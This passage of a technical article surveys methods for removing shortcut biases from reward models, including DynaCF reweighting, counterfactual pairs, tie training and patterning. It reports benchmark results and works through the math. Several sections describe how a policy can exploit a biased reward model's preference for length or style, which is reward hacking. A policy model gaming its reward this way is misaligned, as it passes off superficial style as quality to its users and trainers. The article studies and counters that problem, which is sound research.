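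Training multiplies the pair's ordinary Bradley-Terry loss by w. The edited answers serve only to measure the model, which never trains on them. In the main experiments γ is 1 and w_min is 0.1, so even the most sensitive pair keeps a tenth of its weight. Here are four invented pairs with one edit each:

| Margin before the edit | Margin after | Change | Flip | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 | No | 0.6 |
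| 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | No | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.4 | Yes | 0.6 − μ, but at least 0.1 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | Yes | 1 − μ, but at least 0.1 |

The flip indicator depends only on the edited margin, so a pair that the model already got wrong counts as a flip even if the edit changed nothing. Many counterexample pairs are like this, and the model has a lot to learn from them. The margin change is also measured in absolute terms, so a drop from 5.0 to 4.0 gives a pair the minimum weight even though the model remains almost certain of its choice. This does little harm by itself because the loss is nearly flat at such margins, but the weighting becomes stricter as training spreads the scores out.

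### The rules name the suspects

Nobody labels the shortcuts in the training pairs, but the editing rules specify in advance which kinds of feature to suspect. For chat and safety answers, the rules remove headings, bullets, bold type, filler and repeated sentences, and replace confident or flattering phrases with neutral ones. They also shorten the chosen answer if it is much longer than the rejected one. The rules for mathematics are more cautious. They remove greetings and preambles but keep every equation. The rules for code trim the surrounding prose, obvious comments and unsupported claims of efficiency.

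DynaCF is therefore between the methods that start from a named feature and those that don't need one. A developer doesn't have to specify how strong a bias is or which answers it favours. But if the reward model favours the style of one language model, DynaCF will detect this only if one of the rules happens to change that style.

An edit should also keep everything the reader needs. DynaCF discards an edit that shares too few tokens with the original. The minimum overlap is 55% for ordinary answers, 75% for code and 85% for mathematics, and edits to code and mathematics must keep every number. A pair with no valid edit keeps its full weight. These precautions are reasonable, but an edit with 55% overlap can still remove something important. For example, step 7 in the instructions for assembling a shelf might say to go back to step 3 if the frame wobbles. Removing the step numbers would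 make that instruction useless. A good reward model should give the edited answer a lower score, but DynaCF would treat that correct drop as a sign of shortcut learning.

### Why the method weakens a shortcut without removing it

The 100 pairs in which the longer answer won 80 times show how far these weights can go. Suppose the reward model can detect only length and gives the longer answer a bonus b. In the 80 pairs, an edit trims the chosen answer to the length of the other one, so the margin changes by b and the weight is 1 − b. In the 20 counterexample pairs the chosen answer is already the shorter one. If no other edit applies to them, they keep a weight of 1. Treating the weights as fixed at each step, training settles where

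$$b = \log\frac{80(1-b)}{20} = \log 4(1-b)$$

which gives a bonus of about 0.56, compared with 1.39 in ordinary training. It doesn't reach zero, because a smaller bonus makes the edits matter less and the 80 pairs regain their weight. A larger γ would push the bonus lower, but Liu and colleagues found that a moderate value worked best.

The calculation also depends on editing only the chosen answer. Liu and colleagues count this as a limitation and suggest editing both answers in future. With the present formula, that could weaken the debiasing. In a counterexample pair, the rejected answer is the longer one, so trimming it would change a length-biased model's margin and lower the weight of a pair that works against the bias. An extension to rejected answers would have to account for the direction of the change as well as its size.

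### What happened on RM-Bench

Liu and colleagues trained reward models from Qwen3 language models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer3, a human-annotated preference dataset. They compared DynaCF with ordinary Bradley-Terry training on the same data. The first four columns of figures come from RM-Bench, whose Hard split sets style against correctness.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
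|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary | 91.3 | 74.4 | 41.3 | 69.0 | 83.2 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 91.1 | 78.2 | 50.0 | 73.1 | 85.5 | 66.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary | 90.3 | 76.6 | 49.8 | 72.2 | 86.9 | 67.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, DynaCF | 90.4 | 78.0 | 54.4 | 74.2 | 87.5 | 68.0 |

Hard accuracy rose by 8.7 points for the smaller model and 4.6 for the larger one. Normal accuracy also rose, and Easy accuracy hardly changed. If the models had only come to reward style less, Easy accuracy should have fallen and Normal accuracy should have stayed the same, so they also seem to have become somewhat better at judging content. Much of the style bias remains, however. The gap between Easy and Hard accuracy narrowed only from 50.0 to 41.1 points for the smaller model and from 40.5 to 36.0 for the larger one, and the smaller model's Hard accuracy is no better than guessing.

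The improvement also varied by subject. For the 4-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose by 8.2 points on safety and 5.7 on chat, but only 1.9 on mathematics and 0.8 on code. Cautious editing may be part of the reason, since a rule that has to preserve nearly everything can't reveal much. Unfortunately, mathematics and code are also where an earlier Skywork model did worst on the Hard split. Adding the special rules for those subjects did help. With the general rules alone, overall accuracy was 71.5%, so they accounted for a little over half of the gain over ordinary training.

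Liu and colleagues' only controlled comparison is with ordinary training. They also list three published reward models, but these differ in both training data and starting model. The results don't show whether edit-based weights work better than borrowed answers, a length-biased expert or ODIN's separate length head.

### The measurement goes out of date

DynaCF measures the model it is training, so the scores change as the model learns. To see how much this matters, Liu and colleagues varied when they computed them for the 4-billion-parameter model:

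| When the sensitivity scores are computed | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Never (ordinary training) | 41.3 | 69.0 |
| Once, before training | 38.5 | 66.4 |
| Once, after a short warm-up | 40.2 | 67.7 |
| Repeatedly, at the longest interval tested | 44.1 | 70.6 |
| Repeatedly, at the shortest interval tested | 48.4 | 72.6 |
| Throughout training (full DynaCF) | 50.0 | 73.1 |

Weighting pairs by scores computed before training did worse than no reweighting. An untrained reward model has no meaningful preferences yet, so its margin changes are close to noise, and fixing the pair weights then downweights good pairs more or less at random. Even fixing them from a single measurement after the warm-up, which covers the first 5% of training, did some harm. The model has learned a few preferences by then, but it later learns others that the fixed weights don't reflect.

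This makes DynaCF harder to reuse than a set of weights from a separate shortcut-reliant model, which a developer could compute once and store. It is also uncertain how much training time DynaCF adds. Liu and colleagues report a factor of about 1.12, but they base it on throughput in operations per hour. DynaCF also adds operations by scoring up to four more answers for every pair, so the extra training time is probably greater than 12%.

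### Training on the edited answers

The edited answers can also be used as training data, a method called counterfactual data augmentation. Liu and colleagues added this to DynaCF by applying a second Bradley-Terry loss to the edited pairs. Overall accuracy on RM-Bench fell from 73.1% to 72.6% with a small weight on this loss and to 71.8% with a larger one. The differences are modest, and both versions still did better than ordinary training. Accuracy may have fallen because an edited answer keeps the original's label, so any edit that damages the answer adds a wrong label.

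Bharadwaj and colleagues avoid this by editing the rejected answer to make it look more impressive. They take pairs from the Skywork data in which neither answer shows a given feature, such as jargon, and have GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to use it heavily. The chosen answer should still be preferred, since adding jargon rarely turns a worse answer into a better one. They made between 500 and 1,000 of these artificial counterexample pairs for each feature, added some ordinary chatbot conversations for two of the features, and continued training four finished reward models on the result.

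They measured the effect with the same kind of exaggerated rewrites that had revealed the biases. Miscalibration is the share of test pairs on which the model disagrees with the majority of the human judges. The average across five features fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no change in accuracy on RewardBench. The average hides large differences, however:

| Feature | Change in how often the model picks the exaggerated answer (points) | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% interval for miscalibration |
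|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from vagueness and jargon. The models chose padded answers less often after training, but their agreement with people about length hardly changed. Miscalibration on structure (lists and similar layout) rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. The interval for this change includes zero, so the rise may be due to chance, but a real increase would be easy to explain. Before the extra training, the models chose structured answers about as often as people did, so training them to choose such answers less often could only move them away from human judgement.

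Adding 60 artificial counterexamples to the 100 pairs balances the data, but adding any more starts to teach a preference for short answers. DynaCF adjusts its weights automatically as the bias shrinks, whereas a developer who adds pairs has to choose how many, and the right number depends on how much people really like the feature.

### Pairs that hold either length or content fixed

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, used two kinds of edit to vary length and content separately. They sampled 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the answers. Some rewrites changed the length but kept the meaning, usually by adding or removing filler. Others changed the meaning at the same length, for instance by leaving out a necessary detail.

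Edits that change an answer's length show which pairs to trust less. Kim and colleagues start with a pair whose preferred answer, A, is longer than the other, B. They have a reward model that preferred A compare B with a version of A cut to B's length. They also have it compare A with a lengthened B. If more than half of a pair's comparisons reverse the model's ranking, they call the pair length-biased. With a reward model based on the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA, 23,651 of 49,861 pairs (47%) were length-biased.

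DynaCF would lower the weight of such a pair, whereas Kim and colleagues reverse its label. They train a new reward model to prefer B to A′, and A to A″, a version of equal length with worse content. Reversing the label is riskier because the reference model's ranking of the shortened pair replaces the original preference for A. The new label is correct only if that model ranks answers well by content once their lengths match.

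The method removed the preference for length. Kim and colleagues tested the models on counterexample pairs for length, which were Chatbot Arena comparisons in which people had preferred a much shorter answer. Accuracy rose from 24.9% for an ordinary reward model to 49.3% after further training on the new pairs. ODIN, rebuilt on the same base model, reached 46.3%.

Random guessing would score 50% on that test, though, and the retrained model did little better than chance elsewhere. Its average accuracy on RewardBench was 50.6%, compared with 48.6% before retraining. Accuracy fell from 71.8% to 49.1% on the chat questions and rose from 33.4% to 52.9% on the safety questions. The model seems to have relied on length before retraining, which helped its accuracy on chat and hurt it on safety. Retraining seems to have removed that reliance without teaching the model much about quality.

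The policies give stronger support. Kim and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train policies on the different rewards and compared their answers with those of Llama 2 7B Chat, a larger model:

| Policy | Average length | Win rate | Length-adjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2,061 | 25.7% | 17.0% |
| Ordinary reward | 2,048 | 28.5% | 19.0% |
| ODIN | 1,026 | 11.3% | 12.2% |
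| Reward retrained on the new pairs | 1,118 | 32.6% | 37.2% |

Short answers alone can't explain this result, because ODIN's answers were about as short and did much worse. The retrained reward must have favoured something useful in the policy's own answers that RewardBench doesn't measure. It is unclear what that was, and the result would be more convincing if the reward model also scored good answers above bad ones on a standard test.

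### The editor leaves its own traces

When language models are asked to change one feature of an answer, they also change others. GPT-4o may replace a few words or smooth the rhythm while adding jargon, and a reward model can learn to recognise such changes. To allow for this when testing reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues use GPT-4o to rewrite each answer to add the feature, then rewrite it again to remove the feature. They compare the two rewritten versions, since both have passed through GPT-4o.

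Their training pairs lack this protection, because only the rejected answer is a rewrite. The same is true of Kim and colleagues' two kinds of training pair, in which A′ loses to B and A″ loses to A. A reward model could get all of these pairs right by learning a new shortcut, that text edited by GPT-4o-mini loses. This might help explain why Kim's reward model did so poorly on RewardBench, although nobody has tested that explanation. A simple remedy would be to give the chosen answer a neutral rewrite too. DynaCF is less exposed to this problem because it makes its edits with fixed rules and never trains on them.

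### Letting a program name the shortcut

All of these methods need someone to decide which features to edit. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to have a language model decide instead. Their explainer reads two answers that a reward model has scored and writes a short description of something only the higher-scoring answer does, such as "Restates the original equation before solving it."

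A second language model tests each description with a pair of edits. It adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise the reward, and removes it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower it. He and colleagues then train the explainer to prefer descriptions that pass both tests. Afterwards, between 38% and 48% of its descriptions passed, depending on the reward model and the explainer, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o without this training. Edits that moved the reward at random would pass both tests about a quarter of the time, so the descriptions capture some of what affects the reward, but more than half still fail.

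Most descriptions that pass aren't biases. A reward model may well give credit for correcting a false premise, and it should. To pick out the biases, He and colleagues keep a description only if it comes from a pair on which the reward model disagreed with the human preference, and then have GPT-5.5 group and filter what remains. Starting from 50 pairs scored by a 7-billion-parameter reward model called RM-Mistral-7B, this produced six suspects:

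- padding with little new content
- polished or prestigious wording
- repeating the user's own details back to them
- widening the scope beyond the question
- overly decisive phrasing
- precise statements of uncertainty

The program flagged padding as a suspected shortcut without instructions to look for length. It also detected that this reward model gives higher scores to answers with headings and lists, but it did not flag those features.

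The method uses human judgement when it compares the reward model's preferences with human ones, so it can miss biases that the two share. If annotators skim and take length as a sign of effort, as in the earlier scenario, a reward model trained on their choices would share their bias. The two would then agree on most of the affected pairs, and the filter would discard the evidence. The method is therefore better at finding biases that the reward model has exaggerated or introduced than ones it learned from its annotators. The last item on the list raises a different problem, because a language model flagged stating a range of uncertainty as suspicious, though a careful answer should sometimes do so.

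He and colleagues then used the suspects for debiasing. GPT-4o added each one to rejected answers, and a second call to GPT-4o checked that the chosen answer was still better. They mixed the pairs that passed, 528 to 811 per reward model, with an equal number of ordinary preference pairs. As a control, they trained the same reward models on the same total number of ordinary pairs. The table gives accuracy on RewardHackBench, which tests whether reward models wrongly prefer superficially attractive answers, and on its style category alone.

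| Reward model | Overall: before | Ordinary data | With targeted pairs | Style: before | Ordinary data | With targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% | 74.6% | 79.8% | 78.8% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% | 72.0% | 75.7% | 75.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% | 80.3% | 79.8% | 79.8% |

More than half of the overall gain came from training on more ordinary data. The targeted pairs added another 0.4 to 3.1 points, but on the style category they did no better than the ordinary ones. They helped more on another test, JudgeBiasBench, where FsfairX rose from 62.6% to 70.4%, compared with 65.1% for the control. The discovered biases are therefore useful for debiasing in general, but these results give little evidence that they help with style in particular.

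### Rules that a computer can run

*UNMASK* has a language model write each suspected shortcut as a line of code that returns true or false for any example. The model reads small batches of examples without their labels and proposes patterns, such as a second sentence more than one and a half times as long as the first. A statistical test then checks whether each pattern predicts a label, first on one part of the data and then on a held-out part. A person can read the rules that pass, and a program can apply them to every training example with almost no computation.

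A trained model may not use every pattern in the data. For text classifiers, UNMASK tests whether a model uses a pattern by editing the text to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning. It counts the pattern as used only if the predicted probability drops by a meaningful amount. On a standard dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, UNMASK found ten patterns. The edits indicated that BERT, an older language model, relied on nine of them and its successor RoBERTa on six.

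In film reviews, words like "terrible" and "superb" predict whether a review is positive because they express the opinion that the classifier is meant to detect. Edits that replaced such words without changing the opinion moved the predictions by less than one percentage point on average. The check correctly counted none of the 13 rules tested as a shortcut, whereas correlation alone would have flagged them all.

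On preference data, UNMASK has been used only for the first half of this process. It searched RewardBench 2 for rules, without a reward model or any edits. In the safety questions, its strongest rule detects apologetic refusals, and the rule's predicted label was correct every time the rule applied. It's unclear whether this is a shortcut, because the rule can't separate the refusal, which may be the correct response to a dangerous request, from the apology, which is superficial. UNMASK also can't detect shortcuts that don't fit into a line of code, which probably include vagueness and much of what people mean by tone.

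DynaCF could in principle take its editing rules from UNMASK or RewardExplainer, so that nobody would have to list the suspected shortcuts, but this combination appears to be untested. Someone would still have to check the edits. A human reviewer audited 100 of UNMASK's accepted edits and found that 94 had kept the correct label. That audit was possible because each example had a definite answer, such as whether one sentence contradicts another. With a shortened chatbot answer, the reviewer would have to decide whether it is as good as the original, which is the kind of judgement that the preference labels were collected to provide.

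## Do pairs of equally good answers teach a reward model to ignore style?

If someone has judged two differently styled answers equally good, a developer can train the reward model directly on the pair as a tie. An ordinary preference pair only requires the chosen answer to score higher, which the model can achieve by rewarding many different mixtures of quality and style. A tie requires the two answers to score the same, so any bonus for style adds to the loss.

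Suppose a reward has just two features, quality with weight a and length with weight b, and one answer in a tie is a unit longer than the other. The margin in favour of the longer answer is b. The developer picks the "chosen" answer by flipping a coin, so the expected Bradley-Terry loss and its slope are

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(b) + \log\sigma(-b)\big], \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\!\left(\tfrac{b}{2}\right)$$

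Suppose b starts at 1.39, the bonus that a length-only model learns when the longer answer wins 80 pairs out of 100. If the coin picks the longer answer, training pushes b up with a force of only 0.2, because the model already gave that result a probability of 0.8. If the coin picks the shorter answer, training pushes b down with a force of 0.8. The average is a downward push of 0.3, which shrinks to zero as b approaches zero. The weight on quality doesn't change, since the two answers have the same quality.

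Adding 100 such ties to the 100 pairs lowers the length-only model's bonus from 1.39 to log(130/70), or 0.62, and adding 900 lowers it to 0.12. With more ties, the bonus shrinks toward zero but always stays positive. Artificial counterexample pairs have a stronger effect, but too many of them reverse the bias.

### Where the length bonus comes from

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, work out how much weight ordinary pairs put on a spurious feature. They analyse DPO, which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, but they show that the same analysis covers reward models. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features and that margins stay close to zero, where the logistic curve is nearly straight. With one quality feature and one length feature, their solution becomes

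$$b = \frac{2\,(V_q\,\mu_l - C\,\mu_q)}{V_q V_l - C^2}$$

The differences in quality and length between the chosen and rejected answers have averages μ_q and μ_l and mean squares V_q and V_l. The average product of the two differences is C. The length weight therefore depends on how much longer chosen answers are on average (μ_l) and on how far length and quality go together (C). The table gives invented cases with V_q = V_l = 1 and μ_q = 0.3.

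| Average tilt towards length (μ_l) | Link between length and quality (C) | Length weight (b) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.40 |
| 0.15 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the third case, chosen and rejected answers are equally long on average, yet the model learns to penalise length. The chosen answer tends to be longer when it is much better and shorter when it is only a little better, so penalising length evens out the reward margins. Balancing average lengths therefore does not guarantee a length-neutral reward. This could explain the slightly negative correlations between length and reward that Singhal and colleagues found on WebGPT and Stack after balancing, though other explanations are possible. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) has the same problem. It adds pairs deliberately labelled to counter the style bias in the ordinary pairs, but acknowledges that cancelling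 the average bias does not remove the effect of a correlation between style and how much better the chosen answer is.

Moya and colleagues prove that either source generically puts some weight on the spurious feature, even with unlimited data. The last row of the table is an important exception. There the tilt towards length is exactly what its link with quality would produce, so length adds no information beyond quality. This happens when people choose on quality alone, as the Bradley-Terry formula describes, and the model measures quality perfectly. Real reward models measure length perfectly but quality rather badly, so length still carries information about the quality they miss, and the bonus for length returns.

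### What happens when ties join the data

Ties have no average tilt, because the coin flips cancel it, and no difference in quality. In the formula they change only the spread of lengths. If ordinary pairs make up a share α of the training data, V_l becomes

$$V_l + \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,T$$

where T is the average squared length difference in the ties. The top of the fraction stays the same and the bottom grows, so b shrinks towards zero without changing sign. Suppose length and quality are unrelated, and 30% of the data are ties. The length weight falls to 70% of its old value if the ties differ in length about as much as ordinary pairs do, and to 32% if T is five times V_l. It pays to build ties with large contrasts in style.

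With several spurious features, the proof needs an extra condition, roughly that the ties don't strengthen whatever was driving the model towards those features. The theorem then bounds only their total effect on the margins, so one of them can still gain weight. Suppose chosen answers tilt by 0.2 towards both length and formatting, and these two features have a correlation of 0.5 with each other and none with quality. Ordinary training gives each a weight of 0.27. Enough ties that differ only in length would drive the length weight to zero, but the formatting weight would rise to 0.40, because formatting alone would then account for the whole tilt. Ties should therefore vary in many aspects of style at once.

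Moya and colleagues tested the idea in three settings. In linear models, the weights shrank as the formula predicts. They then tested a small neural network whose inputs mixed core and spurious features together. When they reversed the spurious correlation at test time, the network was right about 25% of the time if trained on ordinary pairs and about 70% of the time if ties made up a quarter of its training data.

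The last test used DPO to train a language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to recommend one of two invented hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. Other details, such as the building's age, the size of the lobby and the number of employees, made no difference, but in the training data they almost always favoured the better hotel. The table gives accuracy with that correlation intact, removed and reversed. Ties make up 30% of the data in both rows that include them.

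| Training data | Intact | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With ties whose irrelevant details follow quality | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| With ties whose irrelevant details differ as much as possible | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

A model that ignored the irrelevant details would score about the same in all three columns. The scores still differ in the last row, so even that model still relies somewhat on those details. In a separate series of runs, making ties 10% of the data raised accuracy on the reversed test from 64.1% to 75.5%, and raising their share to 50% brought it to 86.4%. About half of the gain therefore came from the first 10%.

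### Would more ordinary pairs do the same job?

The models trained with ties had more training data, which might explain some of the gain. But for the neural network, increasing the number of ordinary pairs from 2,000 to 128,000 left accuracy on the reversed test at about 25%. The theory predicts this, because adding pairs from the same source only makes the estimates of the same tilt and correlation more precise. The type of pair also matters, since in the hotel test, training with one set of ties gave almost ten points higher accuracy on the reversed test than training with another set of the same size.

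A different kind of ordinary pair could help more. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, an essay that accompanies the paper, considers asking a judge to decide which answer in each near-tie is slightly better. If the judge were always right, these labels would teach the reward model a little about quality as well as weaken the shortcut. But the essay argues that style is likely to sway such close judgements. If the judge usually picks the longer answer, the new pairs strengthen the bias. Choosing the labels by coin flip avoids this problem and needs no judge.

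### Which ties are worth adding

Training on a tie changes nothing if the reward model already gives both answers the same score, because the slope of the loss is then zero. *Selective Tie Learning* (October 2026) therefore examines which ties to add when a developer can add only k of them.

The method starts with a model trained on the ordinary pairs. It measures reliance on the shortcut by its energy, the average squared contribution of the spurious features to the margins. Squaring makes a bonus and a penalty for length count equally. The influence of a tie is the predicted drop in this energy when the tie enters the training data with a small weight:

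$$A_j = \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla E^{\top} H^{-1} g_j$$

N is the number of ordinary pairs. The vector g_j is the gradient of the tie's loss, which gives the direction and strength of the tie's push on the model's weights. H is the curvature of the ordinary loss, and its inverse converts that push into a change in the weights, allowing for the other weights to readjust. ∇E is the gradient of the energy, so the product is positive when the change reduces reliance on the shortcut. A tie can also have a negative influence and increase that reliance. To a first approximation, the influences of different ties add up, so the best k ties are the k with the highest influence. The approximation gets worse as more ties are added, because two ties with the same contrast have overlapping effects.

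Nobody can directly measure the spurious part of a margin in a large network, so the method estimates the energy as the average squared margin on a separate set of ties, where any margin must come from the shortcut. It approximates the curvature from a sample of 1,000 ordinary pairs.

Another rule takes much less computation because it needs only the trained model's scores for the two answers. It ranks ties by the absolute difference between those scores, m. If the differences between tied answers follow a normal distribution with the same shape as in the ordinary data, a tie's expected influence is proportional to m·tanh(m/2). A tie with a margin of 2 then has about 76 times the expected influence of one with a margin of 0.2.

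In a linear model, the predicted influence had the right sign for 99.8% of ties, and 100 ties with large margins worked as well as about 300 random ones. In a small neural reward model, 500 selected ties worked better than 1,500 random ones. The tests on language models again used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and DPO, with 5,000 ordinary pairs and a pool of 2,000 ties. One test used a new version of the hotel task, and the other used real answers to risky requests, where the safe answer is always preferred. For the second test, the researchers inserted small blue diamond emojis into both answers, usually more into the safe one, and made each tie by pairing a safe answer with a copy that had the emojis deleted.

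| Task and test | 500 random ties | 500 ties with the largest margins | All 2,000 ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels, correlation removed | 85.7% | 92.9% | 95.8% |
| Hotels, correlation reversed | 74.6% | 92.1% | 95.3% |
| Emojis, correlation removed | 77.5% | 81.3% | 84.0% |
| Emojis, correlation reversed | 59.3% | 68.4% | 75.5% |

Without ties, accuracy with the correlation removed was 73.4% on hotels and 71.1% on emojis. The full influence score did about as well as the margin rule on hotels and worse on emojis, so the extra computation had little benefit. Selected ties also did better than random ones in a single run with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model.

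The emoji task is the closest of these to formatting bias, but ties removed the bias less completely there. Even with all the ties, accuracy was 92.6% when the emojis favoured the safe answer and 75.5% when they favoured the unsafe one. Ties also lowered accuracy on data like the training set from 96.1% to 92.6%.

All the figures above come from training a new model on the ordinary pairs and ties together. The researchers also continued training the existing hotel model, as a developer repairing a finished model would. Its accuracy with the correlation removed rose to 86.9%, but its average squared margin on ties also rose, from 27.4 to 32.8, whereas training a new model cut that figure to 0.48. The continued model chose better answers but still gave equally good ones very different scores, and a policy trained on its scores could exploit the difference.

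Neither selection rule needs shortcut labels on the preference pairs, but the researchers built every pool of ties by changing an attribute they already knew to be spurious. The method suits a developer who has noticed that a trained model favours long answers and wants to correct this before retraining. *Selective Tie Learning* does not explain how to build a useful pool when nobody knows what the shortcut is.

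### Ties for features nobody listed

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) try to avoid needing a list of shortcuts by listing the qualities that should matter. Their method, Crome, uses a language model to name the attributes that make an answer good, such as accuracy or relevance, and then to rewrite answers so that one attribute at a time gets better or worse. They train the reward model to prefer the better version in each pair, so that it learns to reward those attributes.

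A rewrite that makes an answer clearer may also make it longer, so training on these pairs alone could create a new length bias. Crome therefore also puts both the original and the rewritten pairs under an unrelated question and labels them as ties. Neither answer addresses that question, so extra length should not raise the reward. Crome then keeps only the new pairs on which a baseline reward model is wrong or has low confidence. Crome improved average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%, and by up to 13.2% on safety and 7.2% on reasoning. These figures are for the whole method, so the ties can account for only part of the improvement.

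RRM also makes ties by matching a prompt with two answers to other questions, and these ties hardly changed its results. *Selective Tie Learning* points out that the theory of tie training doesn't cover such pairs, because the two answers usually differ in content as well as style. A tie between a careful and a careless explanation, both off topic, also reduces the weight the reward model gives to care. A length bonus that applies only to relevant answers can survive this training, as it can with RRM's other borrowed pairs.

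### Where to find ties, and what false ones do

Ties between two relevant answers avoid that problem. The essay suggests letting annotators mark two answers as about equally good. Some companies may already do this but leave those pairs out of training, according to the essay. Another option is to ask a language model to change an answer in many ways without changing its quality, and have someone check the result. Pairs from either source would differ in many features, including ones nobody has thought of, and training on them as ties would weaken the model's reliance on those features too. This is the strongest reason to say the method doesn't need shortcut labels, but the experiments so far have used shortcuts that the researchers planted.

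Some of these ties will be false. If one of two proofs contains a sign error that the annotator missed, a coin-flip label teaches the reward model that sign errors don't matter. In the linear model, when quality and length are unrelated, a quality difference in the ties shrinks the weight on quality just as a length difference shrinks the weight on length. If 30% of the training pairs are ties that differ in quality as much as ordinary pairs do, the quality weight falls to 70% of what it would be without ties. If those ties also differ in length as much as ordinary pairs do, both weights shrink by the same proportion and the model ranks answers exactly as before.

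Slight differences in quality between tied answers do little harm. Moya and colleagues tried ties whose average squared difference was 0.1 in the core features and 5 in the spurious ones, compared with 1 for both in ordinary pairs. When ties make up 30% of the pairs, the formula predicts that the quality weight keeps 96% of its value and the length weight 32%. Answers are probably most often wrongly labeled as ties in mathematics and code, where errors are easy to miss.

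Selecting ties by margin could make this worse. When the tied answers are written to have the same content, a large margin reveals a shortcut. When people judged the answers to be tied, a large margin may instead reflect a real difference that the annotator overlooked, in which case the rule would select these false ties first.

Biased annotators cause a different problem. Suppose they treat two extra units of length as worth one unit of quality. They will call it a tie when one answer is two units longer and one unit worse. A zero margin on that pair requires 2b = a, so the ties keep the length bonus b at half the quality weight a, matching the annotators' bias, instead of pushing it to zero. In the discussion below the essay, its author accepts that tie training can't make a model better than the best judgement available for finding ties. It can still help if careful judges find the ties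 and hurried ones label the ordinary pairs, and the careful judges would have far fewer pairs to read.

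## Can a small benchmark take the place of labels on the training data?

A developer who can't say which training pairs contain a shortcut may still be able to describe how a reward model without the shortcut would behave. On RM-Bench, such a model would do about as well on the Hard split, where style favours the wrong answer, as on the Easy split, where style favours the right one. A method called patterning expresses the desired change in behaviour as losses on the benchmark, then solves for the sample weights that should produce it. It leaves the training pairs unlabelled and unedited. Wang and colleagues applied it with RM-Bench to a reward model trained from Gemma 2 9B on 74,508 Skywork pairs.

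### Measuring how each pair affects the benchmark

Patterning begins with an ordinary reward model that has already learned the bias. Wang and colleagues sample 400 slightly different versions of it by continuing to train with random noise added at every step. A pull towards the original parameters keeps the samples close to them. Wang and colleagues then compare each sample's loss on every training pair with its loss on each RM-Bench split.

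If the samples that do well on a certain pair also tend to do well on the Easy split, then giving that pair more weight should lower the Easy loss. The susceptibility expresses this as a number:

$$\chi_{ij} = -\operatorname{Cov}\big[\phi_i,\ \ell_j - L\big]$$

Here φᵢ is the loss on benchmark split i, ℓⱼ is the loss on training pair j, L is the average training loss, and the covariance is taken over the sampled models. A negative susceptibility means that more weight on the pair lowers the loss on the split. Subtracting L accounts for the weight taken from the other pairs. The name susceptibility comes from physics, where a system's response to a small push can be predicted from its natural fluctuations. Measuring these effects directly would mean retraining the reward model 74,508 times, with a different pair upweighted each time.

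### An example with two pairs

Suppose pair A has a long chosen answer and a short rejected one, and pair B is a counterexample pair with the lengths reversed. Both belong to a large dataset whose average loss is the same in every sampled model, so L drops out. Four sampled models have these losses:

| Sampled model | Easy split | Hard split | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
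| 2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Models 1 and 2 have the higher Easy losses and also the higher losses on pair A. The covariance is 0.02, so the susceptibility is −0.02. The other three entries follow in the same way, with rows for Easy and Hard and columns for A and B:

$$\chi = \begin{pmatrix} -0.02 & 0.01 \\ 0.01 & -0.03 \end{pmatrix}$$

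More weight on A lowers the Easy loss and raises the Hard loss, and more weight on B does the opposite. Now set a target of "worse on Easy, better on Hard", with the Easy loss up by 0.02 and the Hard loss down by 0.02. If s_A and s_B are the changes in the two weights, they must satisfy

$$-0.02\,s_A + 0.01\,s_B = 0.02, \qquad 0.01\,s_A - 0.03\,s_B = -0.02$$

The solution is s_A = −0.8 and s_B = 0.4. Both pairs started with a weight of 1, so A now gets 0.2 and B gets 1.4. The developer retrains the reward model from the beginning with these weights.

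### The same calculation for a real dataset

With 74,508 weights and only three losses, infinitely many sets of weights would meet the target. Patterning uses the pseudo-inverse of the matrix, written χ†, which picks the set with the smallest sum of squared changes:

$$w_j = 1 + \alpha\,(\chi^{\dagger} d\mu)_j$$

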